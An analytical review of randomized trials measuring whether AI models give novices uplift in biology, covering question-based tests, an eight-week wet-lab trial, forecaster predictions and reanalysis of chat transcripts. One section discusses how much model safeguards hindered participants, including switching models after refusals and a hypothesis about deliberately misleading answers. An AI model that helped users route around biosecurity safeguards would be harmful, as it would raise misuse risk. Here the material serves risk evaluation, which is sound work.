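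People with an AI adviser often do worse than the adviser alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) cites a finding from 106 experiments that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. It also warns that a team's accuracy can't show why this happens, because accuracy can rise by the same amount whether people accept correct advice more often or get better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

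The molecular biology scores illustrate the difficulty. Suppose all the participants consulted the best model, received its correct answer 49% of the time and never got a question right without it. To score 25%, they must have rejected about half of the correct answers they saw. But if they asked weaker models, or worded their questions in a way that produced worse answers, and received the correct answer only 25% of the time, they could have got the same score by accepting every answer.

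In the software that tested them, the models were prompted to pick out every correct statement, but a participant had to know to ask for that. One person working on Humanity's Last Exam complained that the model looked for the best-matching answers when the task was to find all the possible ones. This was an elicitation problem that trusting the model more would not have solved.

There is still a good argument that novices relied on the model too little. Controls got 5% of the virology questions right, so novices had little basis for overruling a model that was right far more often. In that position, a person's own judgement mostly adds errors. Other research suggests that people are only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's suggestions on 122 questions where the model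 had low confidence. They adopted 77% of the correct suggestions and 61% of the wrong ones.

The confidence ratings point to the same weakness. When members of the AI group said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally sure controls. The models therefore improved people's sense of when they were correct, but it was still poor.

### What participants wrote about the models

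After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone. The researchers used a language model to tag this text with codes for behaviours such as asking for an explanation or feeling frustrated. They did not tell the model which group each writer was in.

In the AI group, 80.5% of participants asked a model directly for the answer at least once, for instance by pasting in the question, and 83.1% described checking something a model had told them. One instance was enough to be counted in either figure, so a participant who checked one answer in 30 counts the same as one who checked them all. The percentages therefore don't show whether the group trusted the models too much or too little.

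About half (51.9%) expressed doubt about which model to believe. One novice working on a virology question found that Claude and Gemini disagreed about whether a common substance was suitable, and checked outside sources to resolve it. Claude seemed to have missed a potential problem, and nothing in its answer would have warned the novice, who concluded that relying on one model's answer was risky.

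Agreement between models is harder to use. Another participant reported not feeling particularly stuck because the models mostly gave similar answers. Similar answers are reassuring only if the models don't make the same mistakes, which a novice can't easily judge.

An experiment with trivia players suggests how a second opinion can mislead people. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, put 23 experienced players into teams with two AI teammates. On one type of question, the humans first agreed on an answer, then saw each AI's answer with an explanation and a confidence score, and then made a final choice. The teams handled the advice well overall. When their first answer was wrong, they failed to adopt a correct AI answer only 3.9% of the time. But when one AI repeated the humans' wrong answer, that failure rate rose to 64.5%. The confidence scores helped little, because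 when humans and an AI disagreed, relying on the AI's stated confidence was close to guessing.

Biology novices have fewer mistaken beliefs to confirm than trivia experts do, so the effect may be weaker for them. It is still a risk for anyone who asks a second model and stops as soon as it gives the answer they hoped for.

Zhang and colleagues also used the codes to estimate how access to models changed what people wrote. These estimates deserve little weight because they are larger than the share of the AI group that ever received the codes. They estimated that access increased expressions of gratitude by 45 percentage points, but only about 10% of the AI group ever received the gratitude code. They estimated a 37-point increase in the correction of major errors, but only about 17% ever received that code. They used the second estimate to suggest that catching errors may explain the models'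 benefit better than explaining concepts does.

The published rules for the analysis are also puzzling. They exclude any question with fewer than five contributors, but the study's design lists only two people for most of the short questions, or four if that number is per condition.

Even the simple percentages have an unclear denominator. The caption gives a total of 57 participants, but every percentage for the AI group fits a count out of 77, and the controls' percentages fit a count out of 68. Perhaps the researchers counted people once for each set of tasks they worked on. If so, "83.1% of participants" counts some people more than once and gives the ten people who did most of the questions more weight than the rest.

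### No gain on long-form virology

Long-form virology, an expert-level design problem in six parts, was the longest and most demanding task. The control group averaged 0.582 and the AI group 0.534, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Both groups began with up to two hours to study a published paper that documented the task's central method. Zhang and colleagues think the models added nothing because the controls were given the right paper, and finding it would normally be much of the work. One control participant wrote that a model seemed less necessary here than on other tasks, because there was less information to find and summarise. In Meta's planning trial, only the AI group had a store of papers. The contrast fits the idea that some of the uplift in these trials comes from locating information, and that good sources can give a control group the same benefit.

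This is only one task, though, and about 15 people did it, too few to rule out a substantial benefit or harm. Results on the individual parts were also mixed. The two groups tied on the first part, the AI group did better on the fourth, and the controls did better on the second, third and fifth.

Refusals are another possible explanation. When the researchers gave the task to four models working alone, two refused most or all of the prompts. If participants ran into the same refusals, they had less help on this task than on the others. The researchers acknowledge refusals as a limitation of these results but don't estimate how much refusals held back the AI group.

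The refusals also distort the comparison with models. The researchers scored each refusal as zero, so the average model did worse than the novices, which reflects the models' willingness more than their ability. A mistake in the participants' instructions adds to the problem, because they left out a required section worth three of the ten marking criteria for the last part. The researchers marked the humans on the remaining seven and the models on all ten. Both groups of humans had the same faulty instructions, so the mistake doesn't explain the lack of uplift.

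### Did safeguards get in the way?

The study's most quoted finding, after the 4.16 figure, is that 89.6% of the AI group gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safety techniques "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations.

The 89.6% figure comes from the same tagged paragraphs. The code "jailbreak difficulty" marked participants who reported struggling with refusals or safety filters. It applied to 10.4% of the AI group, and the 89.6% is everyone else in that group. The questions never mentioned refusals or safeguards, but they invited participants to describe times when a model had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating. A person blocked several times would quite possibly have brought it up there. The lack of a complaint is some evidence that a participant didn't struggle with refusals, but much weaker evidence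 than an answer to a direct question.

Later accounts have made this finding sound stronger. The study's abstract says that participants "reported little difficulty". Scale AI's summary for a general audience describes nearly 90% of them as "indicating no meaningful barriers", and *From Protocol to Pipette* says they reported no difficulty at all. Most of these participants had not mentioned whether they had difficulty.

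The tagging may also have been unreliable on this point. The tagging model applied a separate code for refusals by a model to 24.7% of the AI group, more than twice the share with "jailbreak difficulty". It also applied that code to 22.1% of controls, who had no model to use. The published list of codes doesn't define this one, so it isn't clear what the tagging model was detecting.

*Novice Uplift?* makes a different objection, that most of the tasks were too innocuous to trigger safeguards, so the lack of complaints was to be expected. The post treats long-form virology as the only plausible exception. That probably goes too far, since several other sets dealt with pathogens or other biosecurity problems, and the researchers mention that models refused questions elsewhere too. But the basic point is sound, because a participant identifying true statements about a routine laboratory technique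 is unlikely to trigger a safeguard. The 89.6% figure combines such participants with those working on the most sensitive task.

This matters because there were so few complaints. If the percentages are out of 77, about eight entries had the "jailbreak difficulty" code. If the 15 people on long-form virology were split evenly, seven or eight of them were in the AI group. Based on the published figures, most of the complaints could have come from that one task, in which case safeguards bothered nearly everyone who did something they were designed to stop. The complaints might equally have been scattered across all the tasks, and a breakdown by task would show which was the case.

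Having several models also made any one company's safeguards less noticeable. The two models that refused most or all of the virology prompts were in the same tool as others that did not. A participant who got a refusal from one model could ask another, and could have forgotten the refusal by the time they wrote their paragraph. The result is relevant to real attackers, who have the same choice of models, but it can't show that each model's safeguards were weak. It may show only that the group had access to the most permissive model on the list.

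Participants could notice an outright refusal, but they would have had trouble noticing that an answer was vague or incomplete for safety reasons. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that plausible but misleading answers would deter malicious users better than refusals, because a refusal is easy to recognise and may send the user elsewhere. *Novice Uplift?* considers this the study's most useful finding, but it is a hypothesis, because the trial didn't deliberately give anyone misleading answers and compare the results. If it is right, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that safeguards had no effect, since participants wouldn't notice the most effective ones.

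In this trial, the safeguards of mid-2025 didn't prevent large uplift on most of the tasks. No participants had a helpful-only model, so the trial can't show how much larger the uplift would have been without safeguards. The result of 0.277 on the virology questions is consistent with safeguards that did nothing or that blocked a good deal of help.

The study reports how often participants used each model, but not how often a model refused a request. The researchers should be able to count refusals on each task from data they already have, and see whether people then gave up, rephrased the question or switched models. Their tool logged every message participants sent to a model, except for Deep Research requests, which participants submitted separately as reports.

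## Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial

Scale AI and SecureBio's novices did all their work on a computer. Someone who can use a model to answer a hard question about a failed experiment may still be unable to do the experiment. Hong and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2025 by putting 153 novices in a working laboratory for eight weeks. Most of the researchers were at Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. They found much less uplift than the written tests would suggest or most forecasters had expected.

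### The laboratory and the models

About four in five participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group. Each group had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours), and participants attended 37 sessions on average.

Participants had five tasks, starting with a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. They then had to grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The researchers treated the cell, DNA and virus tasks as the core of the trial, because someone who fails at any of them can't build a virus from its genetic sequence. They told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it. Participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as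 often as they liked. The staff who scored the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The AI group could use the internet and all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which at the start included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. The researchers added GPT-5 on August 7, about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, in the final week. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists model updates during a study as a threat to its validity and recommends fixing the versions. In this trial, the additions were part of what the AI group was meant to get, so they don't bias the comparison with the controls. But the result applies to a changing set of models, and the strongest ones arrived too late to help much with projects lasting weeks.

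None of the models had safety classifiers switched on. They could still refuse requests, but the materials were harmless and participants worked on the tasks separately, so the models probably had little reason to.

Participants could use the models only during sessions, on laptops and phones that the researchers supplied, and both groups had to promise not to study the tasks at home. The researchers blocked chatbots, AI search summaries, email and messaging on the controls' devices. In a survey at the end, four of the 76 controls admitted to using AI at some point, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. These restrictions made the trial somewhat less realistic. Someone working on their own project could spend an evening asking a model what had gone wrong that day, whereas these participants had to fit their questions into the same four hours as their laboratory work.

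### Four hours of training for both groups

Before randomization, all participants took a four-hour course in using language models. It favoured no company's products and covered prompting, uploading images and documents, and guarding against invented facts. The exercises used general scenarios close to biology, but nothing from the trial's tasks.

Training everyone first kept the comparison fair, because both groups saw any biology in the exercises. Nobody knew yet who would get the models, so participants who would end up in the control group had as much reason to pay attention as the others. Some researchers also train participants to reduce variation in how well they use AI tools, according to people McCaslin and colleagues interviewed.

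The same design makes it impossible to measure what the course achieved. The effect of training on uplift is

uplift with training − uplift without training

and this trial measured only the first term, because everyone who had the models had also taken the course. The second term would have required another group with the models and no course. Alternatively, the researchers could have given a random half of the AI group a longer course, much as some trials in other fields randomize training. Without such a comparison, the result could mean that a good course prepared people to use models that had little to offer, or that a weak course left them unable to use models that had a lot to offer.

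Four hours is also very little compared with 156 hours. Participants may well have learned more about the models from using them for eight weeks than from the course. Hong and colleagues suspect that effective use takes more prompting skill than participants had or developed, and suggest that future trials train people more intensively and more often.

### Completing the core tasks

Only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, four in the AI group and five in the control group.

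| Task | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

So few participants finished that two more in the AI group would have put it ahead of the controls. The researchers chose the size of the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of controls and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, but experts and pilot tests had suggested the work would be far easier for novices than it was. At the controls' actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant about 12% of the AI group finishing. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, with about 17% finishing.

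The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a modest effect but much better evidence against a large one. The 95% confidence interval for uplift runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, well below the 21.6 points that the researchers planned for. The result is far less certain in relative terms, since the AI group's true success rate could be anything from about a quarter of the controls' to more than two and a half times as high. The trial therefore seems more informative when uplift is measured in percentage points, which are probably the more relevant measure for an organisation worried about large numbers of novices suddenly becoming capable.

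### Cell culture and intermediate steps

The strongest sign of a benefit from AI was in cell culture (growing human cells), where the AI group's success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher (P = 0.059). The researchers had chosen in advance to use a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. A two-sided test, which can also detect harm, would have given a P value of around 0.1.

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). This comparison excludes people because of how they behaved after randomization, so it is less reliable than the one that includes everybody. It excludes 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the control group. The similar numbers are reassuring but don't prove that the people excluded from each group were alike.

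The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average than the control group, and its successful members typically needed three attempts, compared with four for successful controls.

Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. It estimates a separate effect for each task but pulls the estimates towards one another, so the estimates for tasks with very few successes also draw on data from the others. For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that access to AI multiplies the chance of success by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. If 10% of controls can do a task, a 1.4-fold increase would mean 14% of the AI group could do it.

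I would not lean on that estimate too heavily.

The researchers decided on this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the interval includes both a decrease in success with AI and a substantial increase. Its upper end is more useful, because it suggests that these models did not triple the success rate of novices like these on a typical task.

Counting only successes also ignores people who got most of the way, so the researchers divided every task except the warm-up into steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all but the last step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, counts 16 of 17.) The steps are not independent, so this result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Someone who reaches the fifth step has passed the first four, so a few strong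 participants, or a larger number who only got started, can put a group ahead at every step. An analysis that counts each person once, by their furthest step, avoids this problem. It gave probabilities of 81% to 96% that the models helped, depending on the task.

When assembling DNA, the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the controls did. But the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates, and the models had often recommended the wrong ones.

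### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the predictions of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The figures are the median predictions for completing all three core tasks.

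| | Control group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters as a whole expected about 15 points of uplift, far outside the trial's confidence interval, and even the superforecasters' forecast of 8 points was slightly outside it. The virologists made the worst predictions of the success rates, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is to learn. But they expected the models to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. If the pooled estimate is about right, the virologists mainly overestimated what novices can do, while the superforecasters mainly overestimated how much the models would help. There were few virologists, though, so their median could easily have been different.

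Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. They also predicted that if someone repeated the trial with newer models, 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

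How far the risk estimates should have fallen depends on why the AI group did so poorly. If the models could not have helped much, the result applies to anyone who might have used them in 2025. If the models could have helped but participants used them badly, the result is less reassuring about someone who would have used them well.

### How participants used the models

Members of the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, made fewer web searches than the control group, and spent more time with the models than on any single website. Their use of the models varied greatly, from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words in which developers measure text) per person over the whole trial.

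Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to OpenAI's or Google's models, although a photograph can show details of a failed experiment that a novice wouldn't know how to describe. Some of them may have sent photographs to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all tokens, but the researchers' records from Claude didn't include files.

Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group's belief that the models were helping them fell, while the control group increasingly believed that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the AI group's disappointment to the models rather than to the difficulty of the work. That seems plausible, but nobody in the AI group knew how they would have done without a model, and the control group was judging something it didn't have. In Meta's hacking trial,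 people's impressions of how much a model had helped were almost unrelated to their measured improvement.

In the exit survey, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and more of the AI group named it than named any single model. A video can show how a technique should look, which is hard to convey in text. But the comparison is a little unfair to the models, because people who found AI helpful had several models to choose between, so YouTube could come first even if more people found AI helpful than found YouTube helpful.

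### Prior experience, tokens and images

The researchers then looked for signs that some people had benefited more than others. They could do this only for cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks.

Active Site tested whether the effect of AI access depended on participants' self-reported prior experience with language models, and found no significant relationship (P = 0.12). The odds ratio for AI access was multiplied by 0.57 for each standard deviation of extra experience, so more experienced participants appeared to gain less. The confidence interval runs from 0.28 to 1.16, so the data are compatible with experienced participants gaining much less, the same, or slightly more.

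This pattern doesn't show that AI experience is useless or harmful. Part of it comes from the control group, where people with more AI experience did somewhat better at cell culture. They had no models to use, so the difference must be due to chance or to something else about them. Self-reported experience is also a poor measure of AI proficiency. Someone who has used a chatbot every day to polish essays may report a lot of experience but never have learned to check a technical answer.

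Within the AI group, the researchers tested whether heavier users did better:

| Measure of use | Odds ratio for success at cell culture, per standard deviation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per session | 1.39 | 0.71 to 2.73 |
| Total images uploaded | 0.95 | 0.59 to 1.52 |

Neither is significant, and Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship in which more use leads to better results. But the intervals are too wide to support much of a conclusion. For someone with the AI group's average chance of success, 68.8%, using one standard deviation more tokens per session corresponds to an estimated chance of 75%, with an interval from 61% to 86%. An increase to 75% would be worthwhile if it were real.

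This trial was too small to establish the overall effect of AI on cell culture, let alone how that effect differed between people. Cell culture was also a poor test of differences in skill at using AI. Participants had little trouble getting usable step-by-step instructions for it, so even an unskilled user could get much of what the models had to offer. Skill might have made the most difference in assembling DNA, where participants struggled to get accurate answers, but only about 12 people in the AI group succeeded at that task.

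### Why amount of use is a poor guide

The researchers randomized who could use the models, but participants decided how much to use them, and their reasons probably also affected their success. A larger trial would have narrowed the intervals without solving this more basic problem. *Principles and Guidelines* makes a similar point about organisations, where AI use and performance can rise together because the people who adopt AI are more motivated. In this trial, heavier use could equally go with worse performance, because participants who were struggling would have more to ask.

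An invented example shows how this can hide a real benefit. Suppose that 40 people find the work easy and 40 find it hard, and that heavy use of a model helps everyone:

| | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| People who find it easy | 24 of 30 succeed (80%) | 9 of 10 succeed (90%) |
| People who find it hard | 4 of 10 succeed (40%) | 18 of 30 succeed (60%) |
| Everyone | 28 of 40 succeed (70%) | 27 of 40 succeed (67.5%) |

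Heavy use raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points for one group and 20 for the other, yet heavy users do slightly worse overall because most of them find the work hard. With other numbers, heavy use could be strongly associated with success even if the model helped nobody. For example, conscientious people might ask more questions and also take more care with their cells.

Token counts are also a flawed measure. They include everything a participant did with the models, but the test covers only success in cell culture, so someone who spent weeks asking about DNA would count as a heavy user. A long, confused conversation also counts as more use than a precise question that gets the right answer at once, and a highly proficient user might well need fewer tokens. Image uploads are hard to interpret too, because people are most likely to photograph an experiment that has gone wrong.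 Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in the METR post that more data is needed to know whether uploading images helps.

### Weak benchmarks or unskilled users?

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why models that beat experts on benchmarks helped novices so little in the laboratory. One is that the benchmarks exaggerate how useful a model is to a novice. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A novice may not know which details matter, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong. Benchmarks also leave out the physical work, such as keeping cells uncontaminated or judging by eye whether they are healthy.

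The other explanation is that participants didn't get the best out of the models. The large differences in use and the missing photographs fit this, though the tests above show that these data can't establish whether using the models more would have helped. If this explanation is right, the trial underestimates what more proficient novices could have achieved.

The researchers think both may be true, and the two overlap. Asking good follow-up questions and noticing wrong answers are part of AI proficiency, but they are easier for someone who knows some biology. A course in prompting might supply part of what the novices lacked, but probably not all of it. The quality of the models' answers matters too. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later read the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice.

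In Scale AI and SecureBio's trial, the models' own scores on the same questions gave some idea of how much help participants had missed. There is no model-alone score for this trial as a whole, because a chatbot can't grow cells, so how much uplift was available remains unknown. Righetti argues that a trial like this may underestimate what the model could do outside it, because the result also depends on how well participants use the model. Many participants may be slow to learn how to use a model, and other companies can take months to build tools that make it more useful. Righetti still thinks the result shows that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their figures as an estimate of the worst case.

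## What conversation records show about failed assistance

The models helped little in Active Site's laboratory, and success rates alone can't explain why. The models may have given bad advice, or participants may have asked bad questions or been unable to carry out good instructions. The researchers kept participants' conversations with the models, their laboratory notebooks, and logs of the websites and applications they used, and these records can help to distinguish between the explanations.

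At 23 prompts per person a day, the AI group would have written about 65,000 prompts over the trial, which is a lot to read. In his post for METR, Luca Righetti lists spotting the wrong advice in hundreds of pages of text as one of the problems that future trials will have to solve.

Hong and colleagues had drawn only broad conclusions from the transcripts. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published a narrower, more detailed analysis. They reconstructed participants' timelines from the trial's metadata and compared the conversations with the notebooks. The timelines mattered because participants worked on several tasks at once, so a conversation on one day might concern an experiment from the week before.

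### A step that needed no laboratory skill

Rodriguez and colleagues focused on one step of the DNA task. Participants had to work out which of 17 ready-made pieces of DNA would fit together to make two target products, and which method would join them. In principle, anyone with the sequences and a computer could do this without entering a laboratory.

Participants had to get this step right to finish the task, and the notebooks made it fairly easy to check who had. The team also expected a model to give correct advice on this step if it had enough context. When planning the trial's size, Active Site assumed that 58.5% of controls and 85.5% of the AI group would complete the DNA task, the largest gap for any of the core tasks. In the trial, 18% of controls and 16% of the AI group completed it.

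Sixty of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials for the task, and the original coding counted 56 of those requests as correct. Twelve people went on to make the right DNA. On those figures, choosing the materials was easy and 44 people then failed in the lab, which looks like strong evidence that novices lacked hands-on skill.

But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, only some of them correct, so a participant who didn't know which pieces to use could get the same code as one who did. The notebooks showed that many participants then tried to join the wrong pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded the step by what each participant used in their last attempt before they gave up or the trial ended.

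| Members of the AI group who... | Original coding, by request | New coding, by use |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Had the right pieces and the right method | – | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had chosen the wrong pieces or the wrong method in their last attempt, and 17 had chosen correctly. The original coding had put the split at 4 and 44. (The other 17 members of the group never requested anything. Two of them had probably left within the first 48 hours, as two members of the AI group did, and others may have been busy with different tasks, since participants could choose what to work on.)

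### The 41% success rate

Of the 29 people who used a workable combination, 12 (41%) succeeded. The original coding implied a success rate of 21% (12 of 56), so the participants' bench work now looks about twice as successful. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval around 41% is wide, from about 26% to 59%.

This is the share of people who eventually succeeded, over several weeks and with as many attempts as they liked. The chance that any one attempt would work was presumably lower. Seventeen people chose correctly but didn't finish. Success required both products to pass strict checks, so some of them may have come close, but bench work was clearly an obstacle.

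The 41% rate may also overstate how many of the other 31 would have succeeded if given the right pieces, because people who work out the right pieces themselves may be more careful or persistent at the bench. If the rate did hold for the others, about 13 more people would have finished, and the AI group's success rate on the task would have been 32% instead of 16%. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the others would have failed anyway, and say only that the rate "could be as high as 41%".

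Coding people by their last attempt probably pushes the figure up further. Anyone who succeeded must have used the right pieces. But someone who chose correctly, failed at the bench for two weeks, lost confidence and tried different pieces counts as having chosen wrongly, even though it was the bench work they failed at. If there were many such people, coding everyone by whether they had ever used the right combination would give a lower success rate. Coding by the last attempt could also push the figure down somewhat, because a person who found the right pieces only in the last few days had little time to use them.

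These counts describe only the AI group, but measuring uplift requires comparing it with the controls. The controls had to solve the same puzzle without a model, and slightly more of them completed the task. To find out whether the models made people better or worse at choosing, researchers would need to code the controls' notebooks by the same rule. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested the right materials at similar rates, but this doesn't settle the question, because a measure based on requests may have the same flaw as the original coding.

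### Following a mistake through the records

The models may not have recommended the wrong pieces to all 27 people who used them. Some participants might have chosen without asking a model, or asked without giving it the sequences. A model might also have had all the information it needed and still given a wrong answer, or given a right answer that the participant misread.

To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to follow a single decision through the records and code separately whether the participant asked the chatbot about it, whether the prompt contained the necessary information, whether the answer was correct, and what the participant did next. The last of these has to come from the notebook, because people don't always tell a chatbot whether they took its advice.

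The distinction matters for available uplift because practice could teach users to include the sequences but couldn't stop a model from answering a complete question incorrectly. A proficient user might still catch the error by asking a second model or checking the sequences in other software.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice and that models from mid-2025 handled low-quality prompts poorly. The trouble therefore probably came partly from participants' prompting and partly from the models' lack of knowledge. When a model that handles vague prompts poorly fails on a vague prompt, blaming only the prompt or only the model is rather arbitrary.

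This kind of coding is also open to error. Two people can code the same sample independently and see how often they agree. Ideally, neither should know whether the participant succeeded, because a coder who knows that an experiment failed may look harder for bad advice. A language model could do the first pass, but researchers would need to check its work, since the automated tagging of refusals in Scale AI and SecureBio's trial looked unreliable.

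### Old prompts and newer models

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made, and are much more robust to poor prompts. In their summary illustration, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong pieces and method, while a 2026 model recommends the correct ones. They expect that future trials could therefore find greater uplift.

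Saved transcripts make it possible to test this sort of claim, because researchers can send an old prompt to a new model and grade the answer. The participant's wording and omissions stay the same, so a consistent change in accuracy must come from the model. An expert can also rewrite the prompt to supply whatever the participant left out, and researchers can then give both versions to both models. Suppose that the shares of correct answers were as follows (the figures are made up):

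| | Participant's prompt | Expert's rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | 30% | 70% |
| 2026 model | 80% | 90% |

Better prompting raises accuracy by 40 percentage points with the 2025 model, but by only 10 with the 2026 model. Switching to the newer model raises accuracy by 50 points with the participant's prompts and by 20 with the expert's. There is no single correct way to divide the original failures into model error and user error, because a poor prompt lowers accuracy more with one model than with the other. But the first row shows how much more accurate the advice could have been in 2025 with better prompts, and the second shows how much less prompting skill matters with the newer model.

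Researchers who test a new model on prompts that an old model got wrong would have to rerun the old model too. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the old model will get some of those prompts right on a second try. Comparing the new answers only with the original failures would make any new model look better than it is.

They would also need the files that participants attached, which Active Site's records of conversations with Claude don't include. A question about a DNA sequence may make little sense without the sequence. Newer models might also have been trained on text about the task. Rodriguez and colleagues' post includes the correct choices, so a model trained on later data could reproduce them from that text.

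Replay is most reliable for the first message in a conversation, since every later message was a response to the old model. If the old model recommended the wrong pieces and the participant asked how to join them, a replay would give the new model a question about a plan it had never proposed. The new model might point out the mistake or go along with it. A real participant who got the right answer at the start would have asked something else, or might have distrusted the answer and gone to YouTube. Researchers could have another model simulate the novice, but they would need evidence that it accurately imitates a real novice's confusion and impatience. Replay can therefore show that the advice has improved, but not how many more people would have finished the task.

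The correction of a few mistakes also does not make 2026 models reliable laboratory advisers in general. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records leading up to 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose the next step. (This test, from the company Gamow Labs, is separate from the LAB-Bench questions that Scale AI and SecureBio used.) The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The scores are low partly because Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that proved too easy and graded answers against the laboratory's actual decision, which may not always have been the only sensible choice.

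The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to choose better. An experienced scientist might put such a hint in a prompt without thinking about it, but a novice often wouldn't know what to hint at, so the newer models had not made this kind of skill unnecessary.

### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

A transcript shows what participants typed, but an observer in the room can also see what they did. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) observed ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had no laboratory experience. They had to get ordinary laboratory bacteria to produce a particular protein. The task took three days, and participants who failed could try a second time.

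The researchers randomly assigned five people to use only the internet. The other five also had ChatGPT o1, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). They communicated with it by text, and the researchers encouraged them to use its "deep research" mode.

| | Control group (5 people) | AI group (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days at the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
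| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Produced protein that a laboratory test could detect | 2 | 3 |

The AI group did better on every measure, but only by one or two people. If the four people who finished at the first attempt would have done so in either group, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and don't claim that it establishes an effect.

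Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes by helping them write another prompt. That was reasonable in a pilot, because it let the researchers see people attempt as much of the task as possible. But it means the AI group had human coaching as well as the AI, and some of the group's apparent skill at using AI may have been the staff's. Controls got help too, and the researchers caution against treating their success rate as what novices could do alone.

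The staff's observations are more useful than the counts. In early sessions, before the team settled on o1, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech as well as text. The team had thought untrained people would find this easier, but volunteers generally found it distracting and ended up relying on text. Some disliked its voice or its frequent questions, and some had trouble positioning the camera. Live video might still help with troubleshooting, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest, but it would probably need a better interface than this one, which was less polished than the products available to the public.

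The same version often told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Someone reading the transcript would have no reason to suspect the instruction was wrong unless the participant complained. The problem seemed to go away with o1, but o1's answers were often so long and detailed that reading them slowed people down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that several observers independently take notes on what people do, including the number and type of their mistakes, without guessing what people think or feel. They also suggest finding the points in a large trial where AI makes a difference and turning them into a benchmark for later models. This is similar to replaying old prompts, except that the benchmark could include pictures and sound from the laboratory.

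They also recommend dividing a task into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the one before, which would have settled much of the uncertainty about the 41%. In Active Site's trial, this could have meant giving everyone the right pieces of DNA and the right method after they had made their own choice. The hands-on success rate would then have covered all 60 people who requested materials, including the 31 whose bench skills are unknown.

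### Gaps in the records, and hindsight

Even complete conversations and notebooks would leave things out. A log can show how long someone spent on YouTube, which both groups in Active Site's trial valued highly, but not what they learned there. Participants wrote the notebooks themselves and may have recorded their failed attempts least thoroughly. Logs also omit the questions that novices didn't think to ask, and not asking them may have set novices back more than any other mistake.

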